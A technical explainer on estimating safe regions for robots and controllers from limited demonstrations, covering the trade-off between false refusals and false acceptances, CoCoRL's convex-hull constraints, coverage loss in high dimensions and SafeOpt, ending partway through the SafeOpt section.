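# Conservatism and coverage in safe regions estimated from limited data

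## What an estimated safe region is and the two ways it can be wrong

An estimated safe region is the set of situations in which a machine may act because the available data suggest that acting there does no harm. Robots, aircraft and industrial controllers work inside such regions, and the description also roughly fits a chatbot that answers some requests and declines others. When there are few data, the estimated region can be too small, so the machine refuses things that are safe, or too large, so it acts where it should not.

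A robot arm carries full cups of coffee from a counter to a table. A person has guided it along twenty paths without spilling anything. A planning program proposes a new path that tilts the cup further than any of those twenty did, and the control software has to accept or reject it.

The *true safe region* contains all the states, actions or requests that are in fact safe, which here means every path that would leave the coffee in the cup. Nobody ever knows it completely. The *estimated safe region* is the set that the software treats as safe, based on its data and assumptions. Each of the twenty paths is a *demonstration*, a recorded example of safe behaviour used to make the estimate. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes between a true and an estimated safe set, and builds the estimated set from safe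 demonstrations alone, as the smallest convex region that contains them.

Twenty demonstrations rarely determine whether a new path is safe. Suppose that whether the coffee spills depends only on whether the cup tilts past a single cutoff angle, that the demonstrations reached tilts of up to 12 degrees, and that the engineers know from one accident that 40 degrees spills the coffee. The cutoff then lies somewhere between 12 and 40 degrees. Wherever it lies, a tilt of 10 degrees is safe and a tilt of 45 degrees is unsafe, but a tilt of 25 degrees could be either. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) presents a program that sorts states this way for constraints with many dimensions, including those on a seven-joint arm. The program checks whether any constraint that fits the data would make a given state unsafe, and whether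 any would make it safe. It then returns "guaranteed safe", "guaranteed unsafe" or "unsure".

The guarantee depends on assuming a single cutoff, which is a *regularity assumption*, an assumption about how fast or in what shape safety can change between observed points. Without it, even a tilt of 10 degrees would be in doubt unless some demonstration had used exactly that tilt. The machine must still accept or reject cases in the unsure band. *Conservatism* means rejecting them, so the machine accepts fewer unsafe cases but also refuses more safe ones.

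### Two errors, and coverage

Suppose the engineers later try 1,000 new paths on a test bench, with water in the cup, and for each one record the software's decision and whether the water spilled. The counts below are invented.

| | Path was safe | Path was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepts | 240 (correct) | 8 (false acceptance) |
| Software rejects | 360 (false refusal) | 392 (correct) |

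A *false refusal* is a safe case that the estimate rejects, and a *false acceptance* is an unsafe case that it accepts. *Coverage* is the share of the true safe region, or of the safe cases met in use, that the estimate accepts. Here it is 240 out of 600, or 40%, and the false refusal rate is the remaining 60%. Coverage of the whole region can differ a good deal from coverage in use. An arm that accepts 40% of all safe paths may accept nearly every safe path its owner wants, if the owner wants much the same paths as the demonstrator.

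The software accepts 8 of the 400 unsafe paths, a false acceptance rate of 2%. Among the 248 paths it accepts, those 8 spill, which is 3.2%. This second percentage depends on the mix of safe and unsafe paths proposed. If a worse planner proposed 60 safe paths and 940 unsafe ones, the software would accept 24 safe paths and about 19 unsafe ones at the same error rates, so more than 40% of the accepted paths would spill.

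Which error matters more depends on the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the two errors false alarms and missed detections, and they contrast elevator doors with an aircraft system called Auto GCAS. Doors that fail to detect a person can injure someone, while a passenger they delay needlessly can usually take the stairs. Auto GCAS is a *safety filter*, a mechanism that checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. It takes over from the pilot of an F-16 fighter and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. During the system's development, one pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off and so lose its protection.

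### Staying safe afterwards

A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet. Hobbs and colleagues use this car to separate the *constraint set*, the states that break no rule at this moment, from the safe set, the states from which the car can also avoid breaking one later. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works out the boundary between them. A vehicle that approaches a wall at speed *v*, and whose brakes can slow it at a rate of at most *u*, needs a distance of *v*²/(2*u*) to stop. A state at distance *p* from the wall is therefore safe only if

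*p* ≥ *v*²/(2*u*).

If a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for a dry road, it needs about 125 metres to stop from 100 miles per hour. At two feet from the wall, its highest safe speed is about 7 miles per hour.

A set of states is *controlled invariant* if, from every state in it, some permitted control keeps the system inside the set at all later times. The true safe region is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no violation. Control theorists call it the maximal safe set or the viability kernel. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to agents built on language models.

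The car's position alone therefore doesn't show whether it is safe. Two feet from the wall, it can stop in time at 5 miles per hour but not at 100. The safe region also depends on what the machine can do. Halving the braking force doubles the stopping distance, which shrinks the region even though the wall is in the same place.

Even an engineer who knew the vehicle and the wall exactly might be unable to compute the region. The standard numerical method divides the space of states into a grid, and Derajić puts its practical limit at roughly five or six state variables. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its region, are easier to obtain, but according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) they generally give an inner approximation, a region that lies within the true one. Hobbs and colleagues give a small example, a weight on a damped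 spring whose position and velocity must each stay between −1 and 1. Using a standard stability argument, they certify an ellipse that fills about 69% of that square. They call the ellipse conservative because it is a valid safe set but not the largest one. Some false refusals therefore come from the difficulty of the computation, and more data would not remove them.

### Why unsafe examples are scarce

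Recording an unsafe example usually means letting something unsafe happen. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, note that the training data in imitation learning, where a robot learns to copy human demonstrations, naturally consist of successes. Collecting a comprehensive set of failures is slow and expensive, and in many real settings infeasible. Failures also vary. When Xu and colleagues watched a single trained policy try to put a square on a peg, it sometimes dropped the square early or late, sometimes left it tilted on the peg, and sometimes never picked it up.

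Failure data is scarce partly because of how people compile robot datasets. These datasets lean strongly towards successful demonstrations, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), and their compilers often discard failed and near-failed attempts or label them only coarsely.

Engineers can obtain some unsafe examples without performing them. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) defines a demonstration more strictly than above, as a recorded path that obeys every constraint and keeps some quantity, such as length, within a fixed factor of the lowest value possible under those constraints. Suppose the person guiding the arm takes the long way round the table. A much shorter path that obeyed all the known constraints must break an unknown one, or the person would have used it. This inference establishes only that at least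 one point on the shorter path is unsafe. The engineers must also know what the demonstrator was trying to minimise, and they learn nothing about hazards that no demonstration had cause to avoid.

The scarcity also limits what anyone can measure. An engineer who has only safe paths can hold a few back and count how many the estimate accepts. This fills in the left-hand column of the table above and makes coverage fairly easy to check. False acceptance is harder to check because the right-hand column requires unsafe paths.

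Whether an estimate made from safe examples alone is cautious depends on the method. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes a simulated robot that must run in a circle without crossing a boundary on either side. An existing method, FISOR, had no unsafe samples to learn from and could not separate states that lead to a violation from those that do not. Its policy drifted away from the recorded data and produced many unsafe moves. The paper's own method, PROCO, assigned costs conservatively, used a model of the robot's motion to find the states near the boundary, and had no violations. This was a single illustrative task, but it shows that missing examples can make the estimated safe region either too large or too small.

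### Moving a threshold and improving the estimate

Many estimates reduce to a score and a threshold. Suppose the coffee arm's software measures how far a proposed path strays from the nearest demonstration and accepts the path if the distance is at most 3 centimetres. That rule produced the counts in the first table. The engineers can loosen the threshold, or they can give the software better information, for instance by adding the cup's acceleration to the score. With invented counts again, on the same 1,000 paths:

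| Rule | Safe paths accepted (of 600) | Unsafe paths accepted (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, 3 cm | 240 (40%) | 8 (2%) |
| Distance, 6 cm | 420 (70%) | 60 (15%) |
| Distance and acceleration | 450 (75%) | 4 (1%) |

Loosening the threshold raises coverage from 40% to 70% but causes 52 more spills. Adding acceleration data reduces both errors, because some paths close to a demonstration jerk the cup and some distant ones are smooth. Greater coverage therefore reduces safety under the 6-centimetre rule but not under the rule with acceleration, although people often assume that it always does.

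Auto GCAS has an adjustable threshold of this sort. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "norm" mode, with safety buffers that suit most flying, and a "min" mode, which shrinks the buffers so pilots can fly low without needless interventions but gives less protection. Such a buffer is a *safety margin*, a band of probably safe cases that the designers reject in order to catch more unsafe ones.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of reducing both errors. The team built two monitors that raise an alarm when a robot's control network is heading for failure. The first uses the network's raw internal activity, and the second uses a smaller set of features extracted from that activity, each with a tested meaning such as "bowl grasped". On one control network in simulation, the second monitor caught 99%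 of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful runs, compared with 95% and 6% for the first.

The gain is modest and rather fragile. On a measure that covers all thresholds together, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, the results were 0.991 and 0.988, a difference within the margin of error. On a physical robot, neither monitor did reliably better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to operators stopping failed attempts too early for the recordings to show much of the failure. They set the threshold by allowing a small fixed share of successful training runs to trigger an alarm. This fixes the rate of false refusals in advance, while the rate of false acceptances depends on the quality of the features.

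### Caution, accuracy and robustness

A cautious estimate can still be a bad one. Suppose software rejects 90% of paths at random. Of the 1,000 test paths, it would accept about 60 safe ones and 40 unsafe ones. It rejects far more paths than the 3-centimetre rule does, but about 40% of the paths it accepts cause spills, the same share as with no check.

An estimated safe region can be so cautious that it is empty. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, trained a simulated agent to steer around a block and let it explore only inside a safe set learned from demonstrations. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the agent earned no reward. It kept failing to reach the goal, the learned safe set shrank with further training until it was effectively empty, and the agent stayed at its starting point. An empty region has no false acceptances and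 a coverage of zero. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to such cases. With the worse planner described earlier, software that rejected everything would be right 94% of the time, because most of that planner's proposals were unsafe.

A region is robust if it stays safe under every disturbance up to a stated size, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. Robust regions are smaller, but the cases they leave out are not necessarily false refusals. Suppose a tilt of 22 degrees is safe on a steady floor but causes a spill if somebody knocks the arm. Rejecting that tilt is a false refusal only where nobody ever knocks the arm. The filter in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) certifies only a scaled-down copy of a robust region, which leaves the controller enough authority to draw the system back towards the certified set. Shrinking a region can remove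 much of its volume in systems with many variables. Scaling each dimension by 0.9 keeps 81% of the area in two dimensions but only 53% of the volume in six.

### Lack of data and inherent randomness

The doubt about a tilt of 25 degrees is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more data. Statisticians call inherent randomness *aleatoric uncertainty*. Suppose that at a tilt of 20 degrees the coffee spills once in fifty runs, because passing trolleys shake the floor. A thousand more runs would give a more precise estimate of the 2% spill rate, so the uncertainty about that rate is epistemic, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out for estimated rates in general. The extra runs would not help predict which run will spill, because that uncertainty is aleatoric.

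The division between random and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely fixed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the same uncertainty can count as random in one model and as epistemic in another. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, likewise notes that measuring additional features can reduce randomness that more examples of the same kind would not. In the spill example, a vibration sensor on the floor would make many of the spills predictable. Randomness that the sensors cannot resolve limits how far the engineers can reduce the safe region's two errors together. At that limit, they can reduce one error only by increasing the other.

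Collecting more data of the same kind also may not help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of ordinary training data gives any information about the setting of a hidden two-way switch, but a single observation from outside those data would reveal it. The coffee arm with only safe demonstrations is in nearly the same position. Ten thousand more paths with tilts below 12 degrees would not help determine whether 25 degrees is safe, while one careful trial at 25 degrees, over a sink, would largely answer the question.

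## The smallest region that fits the demonstrations

The most cautious estimate of a safe region includes a case only if the demonstrations and a stated regularity assumption together imply that the case is safe. The size of the region therefore depends heavily on the assumption.

Any region that contains all the demonstrations fits the data, even the whole space, and additional safe examples cannot rule out a region for being too large. Engineers who want few false acceptances therefore choose the smallest region that fits. A smallest one exists if the permitted shapes are closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two is also a permitted shape. Boxes have this property, and so do convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Regions that cover everything outside a single box-shaped obstacle lack it, because the overlap of two such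 regions usually leaves out two obstacles instead of one. Chou and colleagues handle this case by accepting only the points that every fitting region contains.

### From demonstrations to a convex hull

CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), a method by Lindner and colleagues, estimates a safe region of policies. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, and reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The demonstrators pursue different rewards, which the engineers do not know. For example, one driver wants to turn left and another right, but both obey the same unknown limits.

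CoCoRL begins by describing each policy with a short list of averages. The engineers choose some features, quantities between 0 and 1 that they can measure at every step, such as whether the car is speeding. The *feature expectation* of a policy π is

*f*(π) = E[*f*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*f*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*f*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …],

where *s* and *a* are the state and action at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.9 the weights add up to 10, so dividing by 10 turns each entry into a weighted share of the time. CoCoRL assumes that every safety constraint is a cap on a weighted sum of these entries, *w*·*f*(π) ≤ *c*, with unknown weights *w* and an unknown cap *c*.

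It follows that the true safe region is convex. Suppose two policies both respect a cap, and a car flips a coin before each trip to decide which one to follow. The car's feature expectation is halfway between theirs, so its weighted sum is halfway between their sums and therefore also at most *c*. The same holds for a biased coin and for mixtures of many policies. This argument applies to averages over trips, not to positions. A robot may be able to pass a vase on the left or on the right, and flipping a coin between those routes is safe even though the path halfway between them hits the vase.

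The estimated safe region is then the *convex hull* of the demonstrations, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Take three drivers, with invented numbers and two features:

| | Share of time speeding | Share of time too close to the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 5% | 15% |
| Driver B | 15% | 5% |
| Driver C | 5% | 5% |

Their hull is a triangle, and three inequalities describe it: speeding at least 5%, following too closely at least 5%, and the two shares together at most 20%. These are the inferred constraints. CoCoRL hands them to a standard algorithm, which looks for the policy that earns the most reward on a new task while obeying them. (The Safety Polytope, a later method for language models, also uses flat faces of this kind.)

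Suppose the true rule is that each share must stay at or below 20%. CoCoRL accepts a policy at 10% and 10% because it lies on the edge of the triangle, although no driver drove that way. It rejects a policy at 12% and 12%, which is a false refusal. It also rejects a policy that never speeds and never follows too closely, because it infers a minimum of 5%. The method has no information that speeding is bad, so it cannot rule out this absurd-looking minimum. Its assumption equally allows an unknown rule against driving too slowly.

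The engineers rarely know a demonstrator's true averages. A driver who speeds 15% of the time overall may speed 8% of the time on the day of the recording. Several recordings of each driver give an approximate guarantee that, with high probability, no accepted policy exceeds a cap by more than a small amount. Lindner and colleagues also describe a stricter option, the guaranteed hull. It puts a margin of error around each demonstration and contains only the points that would lie in the hull no matter where the true averages fall within those margins. If the margins are wide, the guaranteed hull can be empty.

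### Why no larger region is certain to be safe

The triangle covers only an eighth of the true safe region, so it is natural to ask whether a cleverer method could safely accept more from the same data. Lindner and colleagues prove that it could not, given what CoCoRL assumes. Their result has three premises:

1. Every demonstration is safe.
2. Every constraint is a cap on a weighted sum of known features, and there may be any number of constraints with any weights.
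3. The engineers know nothing else about the constraints or about what the demonstrators wanted.

For any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints consistent with all the data makes that policy unsafe. The proof uses the faces of the hull as the constraints. Every demonstration satisfies them, and any policy outside the hull violates at least one. A method that accepts a larger region would therefore accept an unsafe policy under at least one set of constraints consistent with the data.

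The result does not say that policies outside the hull are likely to be unsafe. The policy at 12% and 12% is unsafe only if the unknown rules include something like a cap on the total, and an engineer might reasonably doubt that they do. Changing the second or third premise changes the region. The true safe region in the example is a square, 20 percentage points on each side, and the three drivers support the following estimates of it:

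| What the engineers assume | What they accept | Coverage of the true region |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The three recorded points | 0% |
| Caps on weighted sums (CoCoRL) | The triangle | 12.5% |
| A separate minimum and maximum for each feature | Both shares from 5% to 15% | 25% |
| Caps on weighted sums, and less of either feature is never worse | The triangle and everything below or to the left of it | 44% |
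| A separate maximum for each feature, and no minimum | Both shares up to 15% | 56% |

All five estimates are safe here because the true rule happens to satisfy every assumption in the table. If the true rule instead capped the total of the two shares at 22%, the estimates with separate limits would accept an unsafe policy at 15% and 15%, while the other three would still be correct. Other assumptions, such as a Lipschitz bound on how steeply safety can change between points, would give different regions.

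In the driving example, the assumption that less is never worse seems easy to defend and more than triples the coverage, but CoCoRL does not use it. An engineer who can state such a fact about the features probably gains more by adding it than by recording another hundred drivers.

### Results in a gridworld and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL in simulated gridworlds of 10 by 10 cells. Each had 20 goal cells, which gave reward, and 10 limited cells, with four constraints on how often the agent could visit them. During training, one action in five was replaced at random. The team ran 100 random versions of each setting. They compared CoCoRL with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrators' behaviour, and with an idealised form of imitation, which reuses whichever demonstrated policy scores best on the new task.

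CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods learned safe policies. Imitation matched CoCoRL exactly on the original tasks and with new goals, but became unsafe when the random actions were switched off, because a copied policy visits the cells where visits are limited at a different rate when the environment's dynamics change. CoCoRL's constraints limit the visit rates directly, so they still held.

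A two-action example from the paper helps explain why inferred rewards fail. Suppose the rules allow each action at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to flip a fair coin. A reward that makes coin-flipping optimal must value the two actions equally. But then always choosing the first action is also optimal, even though it breaks a rule.

The second test used a simulated four-way intersection. A policy counted as safe if it sped in at most 20% of steps, drove too close to another car in at most 20%, collided in at most 5% and left the road in at most 10%. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found safe policies that earned high reward. It also learned to drive straight ahead from demonstrations that only turned left or right, and the constraints it learned in defensive traffic also worked in aggressive traffic. Inverse reinforcement learning produced policies that earned decent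 reward and mostly avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars when safe driving conflicted with the reward.

Whenever CoCoRL found a policy inside the hull, that policy was truly safe. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found nothing, so the car stood still before the intersection and received zero reward. This default is separate from the hull and may lie outside it. A car with no violations scores zero on all four safety features, and the hull contains that point only if some demonstrator also scored zero on all four.

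These results are good evidence that the method works as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence about real driving, because the demonstrations were synthetic, each driving experiment had only five random repetitions, and the simulator's rules fitted the linear assumption exactly. A policy that collides in 4% of steps also counts as "safe" here, because the constraints limit averages rather than single events.

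### What the demonstrator avoided

CoCoRL's guarantee uses only the fact that the demonstrations are safe. A demonstrator's choices may also be evidence of what is unsafe, as when the person guiding the arm takes the long way round the table. Earlier work by Chou and colleagues uses this evidence by treating as unsafe the more efficient paths that a near-optimal demonstrator avoided.

If the demonstrations are only near-optimal, the method needs a bound on how far they are from optimal. Suppose a demonstrated path is 2.2 metres long and the demonstrator's paths are never more than 10% longer than the shortest safe path. Every path shorter than 2 metres that obeys the known constraints must then be unsafe. To locate the hazard, the method samples such paths that differ from the demonstration only over a short stretch. If a sampled path differs at only one point, that point must be unsafe.

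A small example in a grid of 5 by 5 cells shows how much this adds. Each cell is safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Chou and colleagues counted how many of them remained after each demonstration:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the safe paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using the cheaper paths too | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

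After four demonstrations, the safe paths have crossed 17 cells and left 8 undecided, which gives the 256 possibilities. The more efficient paths prove that six of the eight are unsafe and that at least one of the other two is. No task in this grid would distinguish between those two, because every more efficient path that enters one also enters the other.

The number of cells that a cautious robot may enter is 17 in both rows, however. The more efficient paths showed which refusals were correct but added no cells to the accepted region. In general, a demonstrator who picked the best option from a large safe region would have picked the same option from any smaller region that still contained it, so choices cannot rule out that the true region is as small as the demonstrations allow. In the coffee example, suppose a tilt of 15 degrees would have saved time, but the person guiding the arm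 never went past 12. If the person was choosing optimally, the cutoff lies between 12 and 15 degrees instead of between 12 and 40. The arm still stops at 12, but the engineers now know that they are giving up very little.

Avoided paths can enlarge the accepted region when an assumption about shape links unsafe points to safe ones. Suppose a robot moves along a rail that is blocked along one unbroken stretch. The robot has safely visited metres 2 and 8. On that evidence alone, the blocked stretch could be almost anywhere else. If an avoided shortcut shows that metre 5 is blocked, everything beyond metre 8 must be clear, because an unbroken stretch from metre 5 to metre 9 would include metre 8. Everything below metre 2 must be clear for the same reason.

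Chou and colleagues built their later method on this kind of reasoning, with unions of boxes in place of the blocked stretch. They measured success as the overlap between the estimated and true sets divided by their combined volume, a score that falls both when the estimate misses safe cases and when it includes unsafe ones. Their results were strong when the shape assumption was right:

- For a seven-joint arm with limits on the position and angle of its hand, seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations recovered the safe set exactly. Five imperfect human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, came close.
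- For a simulated quadrotor with limits on how fast it may rotate, two demonstrations recovered the safe set exactly.
- For an obstacle in the shape of a U, the estimates covered far more than those of the earlier grid method, which could certify as safe only the cells that a demonstration had visited.

The team had chosen these demonstrations to be informative, which in practice meant that they pushed up against the constraints. In a further test on the U-shaped obstacle, the team instead used 35 random pairs of start and goal. Coverage grew more slowly than with the chosen demonstrations. Final coverage of the safe set was higher, because the paths wandered over much of the free space, but final coverage of the unsafe set was lower, because many paths never came near the obstacle. Accuracy hardly changed. Uninformative demonstrations thus mainly hurt coverage and did not make the method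 less safe.

A wrong assumption about shape makes the estimate less safe. When the method tried to describe the U with two boxes, one fewer than it needs, its accuracy fell. Using three boxes restored the guarantee, but coverage dropped temporarily. Engineers who do not know how many boxes they need can assume too many, which keeps the estimate safe but makes it smaller. No amount of data can confirm that the assumed number is high enough, because some part of the hazard may never have affected any demonstration.

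In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) relaxed the requirement to know what the demonstrator was trying to minimise. They found that the range of possible objectives matters more than the number of unknown parameters. Their method recovered an obstacle completely with 20 unknown cost parameters that all penalised long movements, but learned nothing with two parameters that could be negative, because a demonstrator who preferred long paths would have taken the detour even without an obstacle.

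Chou and colleagues also dropped the assumption that people find the best path overall, and required only that no small change would improve the path. This weaker assumption supports fewer conclusions. In one of their examples, the older method certified a whole area as unsafe and the newer one certified nothing, because an obstacle as thin as a line would have explained the same paths. But when a demonstrator has overlooked a better route, the older method can declare that route unsafe, which can lead to further conclusions based on that mistake.

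### How coverage falls with dimension

To see what happens with more features than in the examples so far, suppose the true safe region is a box in *d* dimensions, and the engineers record 100 safe points drawn uniformly at random from it. They correctly assume the region is a box and accept the tightest box around the points.

Along any one side, the 100 points cut the length into 101 gaps with the same average size. The tightest box misses the two gaps at the ends, so it spans 99/101 of the side on average. The sides are independent, which gives an expected coverage of

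(99/101)^*d*.

The loss in each dimension is only 2%, but the losses compound. With *n* points in *d* dimensions, the expected coverage is roughly e^(−2*d*/*n*), so the number of points needed for a given coverage grows in proportion to *d*. Covering 90% of a 100-dimensional box takes about 1,900 points.

The convex hull does much worse, because it also cuts off the corners. The following figures are for the same 100 random points:

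| Dimensions | Tightest box | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 88% |
| 20 | 67% | under 1% |
| 100 | 14% | 0% |

The last entry is exactly zero because a hull needs at least *d* + 1 points to have any volume. Three points in a room, for example, span only a flat triangle.

An identity published by the statistician Bradley Efron in 1965 connects the size of a hull to its number of corners. Take *n* + 1 random points from a region of volume *V*. Each point is a corner of their hull exactly when it lies outside the hull of the other *n*. The expected share of points that are corners is therefore the chance that a new point falls outside a hull of *n* points:

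E[volume of the hull of *n* points] / *V* = 1 − E[number of corners among *n* + 1 points] / (*n* + 1).

The convex hull of 101 random points in a square has about 12 corners on average, so the hull of 100 points contains a new point about 88% of the time, as the table shows. In high dimensions, nearly every point is a corner, so nearly every new point falls outside the hull.

The argument holds for any source of independent safe cases, not just uniform sampling. The expected share of corners is the chance that the next case from that source falls outside the hull, so engineers can estimate coverage in use without collecting new data. If 60 of 100 demonstrations are corners of the hull, the system will probably refuse about 60% of further safe cases of the same kind. The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the expected coverage of a box. A box has 2*d* sides, and usually one point touches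 each, so the chance that the next case falls outside is at most 2*d*/(*n* + 1), or about 40% for 100 demonstrations in 20 dimensions.

Choosing the points well helps in some regions and not in others. The hull of a box's corners is the whole box, although a box in 20 dimensions has about a million corners. A ball has no corners, and György Elekes proved in 1986 that the hull of *n* points in a *d*-dimensional ball covers at most *n*/2^*d* of the ball's volume, wherever the points are. For 100 points in 20 dimensions, that is about 0.01%.

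Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that real data behave in much the same way. They concluded that new points almost never fall inside the hull of the training set when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. In common image collections, the share of test images inside the hull dropped quickly towards zero as they considered more dimensions. A system that refused everything outside the hull would therefore refuse nearly all test images, even though image classifiers label most of them correctly.

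### How many demonstrations CoCoRL needs

CoCoRL can still earn high reward from a hull with little volume. If the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, some corner of the true safe region is always among the best safe policies. A demonstrator who behaves optimally provides such a corner. Once the demonstrations include the best corner for a new task, CoCoRL loses no reward on that task, no matter how much of the safe region it rejects.

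Lindner and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose the new task comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks, and the true region has *N* corners. The chance of falling short of the best safe reward is at most δ once the number of demonstrations *k* satisfies

*k* ≥ log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − δ/*N*).

For δ = 0.05, this gives about 1,060 demonstrations for 10 corners and about 15,200 for 100. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. If every corner were equally likely to be the best one, 29 demonstrations would be enough for 10 corners and 299 for 100. The bound is larger because it has to allow for corners that are rarely the best.

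The published bound is also looser than necessary. A corner that is best with probability *p* causes a loss only if all *k* demonstrators missed it and it is best for the new task, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*)^*k*. The published proof drops the leading *p* for the more common corners. With that factor kept, the probability is at most 1/(e*k*) for each corner, so *N*/(eδ) demonstrators are enough, or 74 for 10 corners and 736 for 100.

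Even the tighter count grows in proportion to the number of corners, and a box in *d* dimensions has 2^*d* corners. The tighter count is therefore about 7,500 demonstrations in 10 dimensions and 7.7 million in 20. In simple tests with a single state, Lindner and colleagues found that CoCoRL needed more demonstrations as the number of features rose, while the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference. All the policies it returned in those tests were safe.

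The bound for imperfect demonstrators, who are more likely to choose better policies but don't always choose the best one, is much less useful. With four features, 10 corners, γ = 0.9 and a moderate level of noise (a rationality parameter of 1), it requires more than 10¹⁸ demonstrations. The proof also treats a probability density at a corner as a probability. A noisy demonstrator choosing from a continuous range of policies would land exactly on a corner with probability zero. The claim that noisy demonstrations eventually lead to no loss therefore seems to need either a finite set of policies or a weaker conclusion, such as a loss that shrinks towards zero. The safety guarantee is unaffected, since it requires only that the demonstrations are safe.

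### Conservative concepts

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed similar caution for much more capable AI systems. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to train a classifier to form *conservative concepts*, which are useful but leave out highly atypical examples and edge cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with burritos on the website Arbital. Given some example burritos, the machine should draw a fairly simple boundary that admits as few things as possible, so that the next thing it makes is a burrito.

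Such a machine needs so few false acceptances because it searches for designs. An ordinary classifier judges cases that arrive from elsewhere, so if one accepted design in a million is poisonous, it will seldom meet that design. A machine that looks for the cheapest acceptable burrito may well find it, if the poisonous ingredient happens to be cheap. CoCoRL's planner also searches, for the highest reward anywhere in its estimated region. When a system selects its own cases, a low average rate of false acceptance doesn't show that the ones it selects are safe.

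The proposal described a research problem but did not solve it. The smallest set that contains the example burritos is the examples themselves, so "as few things as possible" has to be weighed against simplicity, and the proposal does not specify how much weight each should get. In the table of driving assumptions, the same three demonstrations supported estimates with anywhere from 0% to 56% coverage. The choice among those estimates was based on knowledge about driving that was not in the demonstrations.

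The choice of features is at least as difficult. A boundary defined by size, weight and a list of ingredients will admit a burrito containing a toxin that isn't on the list. Measuring more properties would help exclude it, but almost every new burrito would then fall outside the hull of the old ones, for the reasons that Efron's identity makes clear. Lindner and colleagues met a mild form of this problem at their intersection, where they had nine features and inferred constraints from only the four that recorded violations. They note that the method would also work with all nine, but would need more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to learn that the other five were harmless.

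## Enlarging the region by testing and by asking

To enlarge a safe region estimated from a fixed set of demonstrations, a system needs new evidence about the cases it rejects. It can run tests inside the region and use the results to certify neighbouring cases, or it can ask a person about rejected cases.

### How SafeOpt grows a region from a safe start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for a system's best setting while testing only settings it has already certified as safe. One intended application was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, for whom a bad pattern can be painful.

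Suppose the engineers want the coffee arm to move faster. After each run they record a safety score, the distance in centimetres from the rim down to the highest point the coffee reached. A score below 0 means a spill. They already know the arm is safe at 0.5 metres per second. SafeOpt needs a *seed set* of at least one setting known to be safe, because otherwise the first test could cause a spill.

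The score varies a little from run to run, and most speeds are untested. SafeOpt therefore fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every speed. The standard deviation is small near the tested speeds and grows further away. A function called the kernel, which the engineers choose, determines how quickly the influence of a test fades with distance. SafeOpt then puts an interval around each estimate,

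estimate ± √β × standard deviation,

and treats the two ends as lower and upper bounds on the true score. A larger β makes the intervals wider and the algorithm more cautious. For the proof, Sui and colleagues use β = 2*B* + 300γ log³(*t*/δ) at test number *t*, where *B* limits how large and irregular the score function can be, γ measures how much *t* tests could reveal about it, and δ is the probability of failure that the engineers will tolerate.

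The intervals alone say little about speeds far from any test, so SafeOpt adds a regularity assumption. It assumes that the score is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it never changes by more than *L* for each unit of change in the setting. If ℓ(*x*) is the lower bound at a certified setting *x*, and *h* is the lowest safe score, SafeOpt certifies a new setting *x*′ whenever

ℓ(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

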